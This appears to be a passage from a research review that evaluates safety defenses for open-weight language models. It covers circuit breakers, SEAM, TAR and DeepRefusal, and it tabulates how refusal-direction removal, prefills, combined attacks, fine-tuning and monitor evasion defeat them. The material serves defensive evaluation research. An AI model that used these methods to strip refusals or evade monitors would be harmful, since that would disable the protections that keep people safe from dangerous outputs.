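*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) helps show how much of a high rate comes from repeated tries. It studies two defenses against harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. With SEAM, harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities, while TAR trains the model to keep refusing after simulated attacks. Kuo and colleagues edited the weights to remove a refusal direction, rather than fine-tuning the model, and tried 96 slightly different versions of the edit.

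| Versions of the edit tried on each request | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| One, picked at random | 4% | 5% |
| One, picked because it worked on other requests | 58% | 6% |
| All 96, counting any success | 73% | 26% |

The bottom row alone does not show how much each rate depends on trying many edits. A single well-chosen edit was enough for most of the 73% against SEAM, but no single edit worked well against TAR, where the 26% depends on trying many.

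### Removing the refusal direction

Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusal direction from a model that has a circuit breaker. Xie and colleagues did this both with a direction computed from the defended model and with one taken from the original, undefended model.

| Model | No added defense | Circuit breaker, own direction | Circuit breaker, original model's direction | DeepRefusal, own direction | DeepRefusal, original model's direction |
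|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 1.2% | 48.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 66.0% | 7.9% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Xie and colleagues found that the attack almost never succeeds against the Llama-3 circuit breaker when it uses the defended model's own direction. But it succeeds on nearly half of the requests when the direction is computed from the original Llama-3, which Meta publishes. On Llama-2, the defended model's own direction works better. An attacker would try both directions, so the fair success rates against circuit breakers are at least 48.0%, 66.0% and 39.5%.

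Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible explanation, which would fit Llama-3 but not Llama-2, is that rerouting scrambles the activations on harmful requests. The usual difference in means would then no longer find the refusal direction, although the model would still rely on it. This would resemble gradient masking, because the defense would disrupt the attacker's measurement without removing the weakness. Le and colleagues saw something similar in their own circuit-breaker model, where rerouting broke the contrast between activations that their edits depended on.

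DeepRefusal, which trains the model without the refusal direction, did better on all three models. Xie and colleagues also tried three other ways of constructing a refusal direction on Llama-3, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time.

Xie and colleagues say that an attacker who controls the activations is unrealistically strong. This is true for hosted models but seems wrong for open-weight models, because an attacker can write the change to the activations into the weights once and then use the model normally.

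Such an attacker can also combine the edit with a prefill. Kuo and colleagues tested this on Llama models with 3 billion parameters, using any-success counting for the edits:

| Model | Prefill alone | Edit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with SEAM | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B with TAR | 3% | 22% | 13% |

Testing the two attacks separately would badly understate the risk for the original model and SEAM. Against TAR, however, the combined attack did worse than the edit alone. Nobody seems to have published a test of the combined attack on circuit breakers or DeepRefusal.

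### Optimizing against a monitor

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that probes that caught most ordinary jailbreaks could miss nearly all harmful answers when an attacker optimized against them. High detection rates on existing attacks, including prefills, are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch an attacker who knows it. The practical risk is mainly to hosted services, because someone running open weights can leave the monitor out.

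### One prefill or many?

Most tests of prefills on defended models fall well short of the adaptive standard. Zou and colleagues used a single prefill that restated the request. Kuo and colleagues used the same general phrase for every request and acknowledge that optimized prefills could be more effective.

Kuo and colleagues' prefilled phrase worked on only 10% to 20% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B with no added defense. Zou and colleagues' prefills worked on 84.9% against Llama-3-8B, a similar model. The request sets and model versions differ, but both groups used HarmBench judges, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the prefills. A defense tested against such a weak prefill can look good without adding much protection.

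In Struppek and colleagues' tests on six recent models, prefills that restated the specific request and agreed to it had an average success rate of 47.1%, compared with 73.7% for the most successful kind of prefill.

Some groups have varied other parts of the attack, such as the length of the prefill. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) varied the request. It trains a model to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying, and it tested one fixed opening with plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The model's safety score fell by an average of 3.68%, which is a good result but weak evidence about other openings. The defense also doesn't act on activations.

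No published study seems to have tested a representation-level defense against a wide range of prefill styles or against prefills optimized to defeat it. Struppek and colleagues' study covers many prefill styles but doesn't include a model with a circuit breaker, and it leaves automatic prefill optimization to future work.

This gap leaves a lot of room for error. Take the 3.3% success rate of Zou and colleagues' prefills against the Llama-3 circuit breaker, and suppose an attacker has 115 prefills that each work equally well. If the same 3.3% of requests fail every time, the attacker still breaks only 3.3% of them. If each prefill has an independent 3.3% chance on every request, the attacker breaks

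1 − (1 − 0.033)¹¹⁵ ≈ 98%

of them. A test with one prefill per request can't distinguish between these cases, and neither calculation allows for some prefills being more effective than the one tested.

There is slight evidence that failures may cluster on certain requests. The Mistral circuit breaker gave harmful answers to 4.9% of requests both with the prefill and without it, as would happen if some requests fell outside its training and it failed on them regardless. But Zou and colleagues don't report whether they were the same requests. Their models are public, so it would be easy to check by running them on a varied set of prefills.

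Tailored prefills, which worked well against GPT-OSS-120B, are a further concern, because nobody knows whether an attacker could find similar weaknesses in rerouting.

### Fine-tuning the weights

Rerouting slightly changes the weights, so further training can undo it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their models, in which circuit breakers suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology. They fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about that subject and, separately, on WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles.

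The circuit breakers rapidly lost their effect after further training, even on WikiText, which is drawn from Wikipedia articles. Adding latent adversarial training (LAT) didn't prevent this. An attacker therefore needs no harmful data to remove this protection, and a well-meaning developer could remove it by accident.

The models that had never seen the dangerous material did much better. Fine-tuning on WikiText did not give them knowledge of it, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the relevant papers, or about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier defenses added after pretraining had lasted for only dozens or hundreds of examples. They add that data may be the main obstacle for an attacker, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. This obstacle protects only models that lack the knowledge, not models in which a circuit breaker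 suppresses it.

Data filtering combined with circuit breakers resisted both prompts with worked examples and attacks on the activations better than filtering alone. But no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

These experiments measured knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues tested whether models refuse harmful requests. They used five published versions of Llama-3-8B: a circuit breaker, ReFAT, LAT, TAR, and Simko and colleagues' triplet-loss variant. They ran nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each kind that involved fine-tuning. From these they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes attacks that succeed only by badly damaging the model's general abilities.

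All 21 models in the study, defended or not, reached a harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The undefended Llama-3-8B reached 0.88 and the triplet-loss version 0.87. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but the TAR model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

After malicious tampering, the circuit-breaker, ReFAT, LAT and triplet-loss models refused about 9% to 13% of requests, close to the undefended model's 10%. The circuit breaker normally produces gibberish instead of refusals, so a low refusal rate alone wouldn't prove that it had failed. But the harm score also depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, so gibberish could not have scored above 0.74.

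Defenses against one kind of tampering also don't reliably help with another. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which makes harmful answers less likely in a copy of the model with its refusal direction removed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of attacks that remove this direction fell from 99% to 65% with ART, but fine-tuning worked on about 77% of requests both before and after.

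Le and colleagues found one exception when they trained a model to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then added a circuit breaker to keep it hidden. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the lost accuracy. The model still had the ability, since it did nearly as well as the original when given the password. So rerouting can withstand some fine-tuning, at least when the goal is to recover accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But Le and colleagues claim only that it withstood the interventions they tried, and Hossain and colleagues' search over many settings is a harder test.

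Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that showing harmful information is gone from a model's activations is not enough to certify that the model resists tampering. Two models can compute exactly the same function and still learn at very different speeds.

For example, suppose part of a model multiplies its input by w = u × v. The pairs u = 1, v = 1 and u = 100, v = 0.01 both give w = 1, so the outputs are identical. But a small step of gradient descent changes w in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and about 10,000 for the second. Fine-tuning would therefore initially change w about 5,000 times as fast with the second pair.

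Rosati and colleagues construct a case in which both of their measures of harmful information are zero, yet the model recovers in a single step. A probe that finds nothing harmful in a rerouted model's activations therefore can't show how long the defense would survive fine-tuning.

For many of the models in these studies, an attacker can skip fine-tuning and download the original version without the circuit breaker. Resistance to fine-tuning matters most when a developer publishes only the defended version or sells fine-tuning on a hosted model. A hosted service can still run an external monitor after a model is fine-tuned. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the header probe still caught most deep prefills after fine-tuning.
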